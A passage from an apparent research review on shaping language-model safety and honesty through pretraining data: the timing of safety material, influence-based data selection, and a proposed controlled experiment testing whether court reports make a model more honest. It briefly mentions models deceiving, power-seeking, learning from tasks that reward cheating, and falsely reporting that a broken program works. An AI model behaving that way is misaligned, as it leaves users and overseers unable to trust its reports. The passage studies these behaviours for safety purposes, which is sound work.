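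With ordinary sampling, the safest models before and after instruction tuning were those that started seeing the material after 20 or 60 percent of training. Before instruction tuning, the model that never saw it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 percent worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best on most tests, probably because the model had longer to associate the marker with harmful text. A developer therefore has to know how people will run the model before choosing a schedule.

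The average score on general benchmarks was highest, at 37.2, when the material was included from the beginning of training. It was 36.7 when the material was introduced 20 percent of the way through, 35.6 at 60 percent and 36.1 without it. Most of the gap came from trivia, where the score fell from 12.7 with the earliest start to about 6 with the latest start or none. The reason is uncertain. The rewritten pages may contain facts that the safe pages lack, but Maini and colleagues found almost no loss of trivia knowledge from training only on safe pages. Models given the material early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary sampling, and slightly more with SafeBeam.

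Timing and amount changed together in this experiment. The model that started safety training immediately had safety material in its mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60 percent had it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. That rules out more always being better, but there could still be a best amount that the middle schedules happened to be closer to. Placing the same number of safety tokens early, midway or late in training would separate the effect of timing from that of amount. The error bars don't show how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated, because they come only from sampling each model's answers repeatedly.

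Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, which targets the model's own choices more directly than refusals do. They conclude that this doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the corpus, which makes it easier to add to an existing training process.

### Selecting data by measured influence

In all of these studies, researchers decided in advance which text was likely to matter. Influence scores could in principle replace that judgment with a measurement. But Matlin and colleagues argue that a ranking of documents is of limited use by itself, because it applies only to one model at one point in its training, and further training on documents the model has already learned from may have no effect.

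In their view, the distinctive value of attribution is explanation. Researchers would look at the most influential documents, propose a property that the documents share and test whether changing that property in the data changes the model. The property is only a hypothesis until it is tested, because documents that share a topic often share a source and vocabulary too. If the test confirms it, researchers can use the property to filter new text with little compute, since they don't need to compute gradients again.

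Matlin and colleagues also want attribution to outperform competing methods when total compute is equal. If computing and interpreting the scores takes as much compute as training on 3 billion tokens, a competing method that needs almost no compute, such as a simple text classifier, should get 3 billion additional training tokens or a search for a better mixture that uses the same amount of compute. Otherwise attribution could look better only because it used more compute.

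Matlin and colleagues outline one such contest. Researchers would find a property using 10 billion tokens of text, turn it into a filter, and apply the filter to a separate pool of 20 billion. They would then train one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion selected tokens, with at least three seeds per method. The filter would have to beat the best rival on new tests of the target behavior without lowering any other accuracy score by more than about half a point. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if filters derived from attribution can't do this. Their paper proposes this research but reports no experiments, so it isn't yet a reason to use the method. Results from fine-tuning suggest that rival methods will be hard to beat. Paulo and colleagues found that an ordinary harmfulness classifier worked about as well as influence functions on a mixture of good and bad advice.

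*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) chose pretraining data by its influence on toxicity and confirmed the result by retraining models from scratch. If toxicity doesn't count as a disposition, no one has yet done this for a disposition. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the documents had little effect, and Matlin and colleagues report that removing half cut toxicity by 33 percent but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Suppressing what the model learned from short passages worked, and it affected only about 2 percent of the tokens. Tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models of up to one billion parameters.

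Retraining confirmed this result, but toxic language is an easy target because it is visible in the text. A classifier might find the same tokens with less compute. All the models trained on the same corpus, so it is unclear whether the selection rule would work on another. *PRISM* (2026) applies influence scores to dishonesty, but it removes risky examples from fine-tuning data and repeats only the fine-tuning. No study appears to have selected pretraining data by its influence on honesty, deception or power-seeking and then retrained a model to test the effect.

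### Testing a proposal: court reporting and honesty

Suppose a developer proposes adding court reports to a model's pretraining data to make the model more honest. The reports could increase or reduce its honesty, because they describe witnesses under oath and lies exposed under questioning, but also many people lying, some of them successfully. The developer has 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and 5 billion tokens of court reports.

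A sound test would start with three models, each trained on 505 billion tokens.

| Model | Shared text | Remaining 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 billion tokens | More ordinary text |
| Court reports | 500 billion tokens | Court reports |
| Control | 500 billion tokens | Sports reports from the same newspapers |

Matching the number of tokens rules out longer training as the explanation for the improvement. The sports reports test whether any carefully edited journalism would have the same effect. If both kinds of report make the model more honest by the same amount, the courtroom content is irrelevant. Training a fourth model on the court reports with every mention of oaths, lies and perjury rewritten would show whether those passages are responsible.

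The experiment has to measure honesty rather than accuracy. A model trained on court reports learns about law, so it might answer more legal questions correctly without being any less willing to deceive. The test by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues measures honesty separately from accuracy by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs.

The test questions should all involve situations that don't appear in the added documents, such as a landlord who wants a flattering description of a damp apartment. A model that has read thousands of trials may have learned to be careful with the truth only when the prompt sounds like a trial. The developer should also keep the final test questions separate from any used to choose the data. Paulo and colleagues checked whether reusing questions had affected their results by computing influence scores from only half of their test questions, and the results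 on the full test were much the same.

Repeating each run with several seeds helps distinguish a real effect from chance. In a made-up example, the baseline lies in 38, 42 and 46 percent of cases across three seeds, and the model trained with court reports lies in 37, 40 and 43 percent. The averages differ by 2 points, but a developer who trained each model once could have seen lying fall by 9 points or rise by 5. Training three models with three seeds each takes nine runs. If each run used as much compute as the main models that Tice and colleagues trained, all nine would take about 180,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Much smaller models would need less compute, but methods that predict the best mixture from tiny runs work only for behaviors that tiny models already show, and honesty isn't one. Adding the reports only in midtraining, to copies of one pretrained model, would save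 most of the compute but would leave variation in pretraining untested.

Each model then needs the full post-training that a released assistant would get, including reinforcement learning on code and tool use, to rule out an effect that exists only in the base model. Post-training might make all three models equally honest, or a few tasks that reward cheating might outweigh anything the models learned from the court reports. The developer should also test again after some harmless fine-tuning, since the models trained by Maini and colleagues looked equally safe until they were fine-tuned on mathematics.

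Finally, the test should include tasks in which the model acts, because multiple-choice scores can rise for reasons unrelated to behavior. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, a model could have scored 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. A model might similarly learn to spot the option that sounds honest. An agentic test could give the model a program that it fails to repair, then have it report to a user who hopes to hear that everything works. The developer would count false reports and evasive ones separately, because a model could avoid false reports by evading the question.
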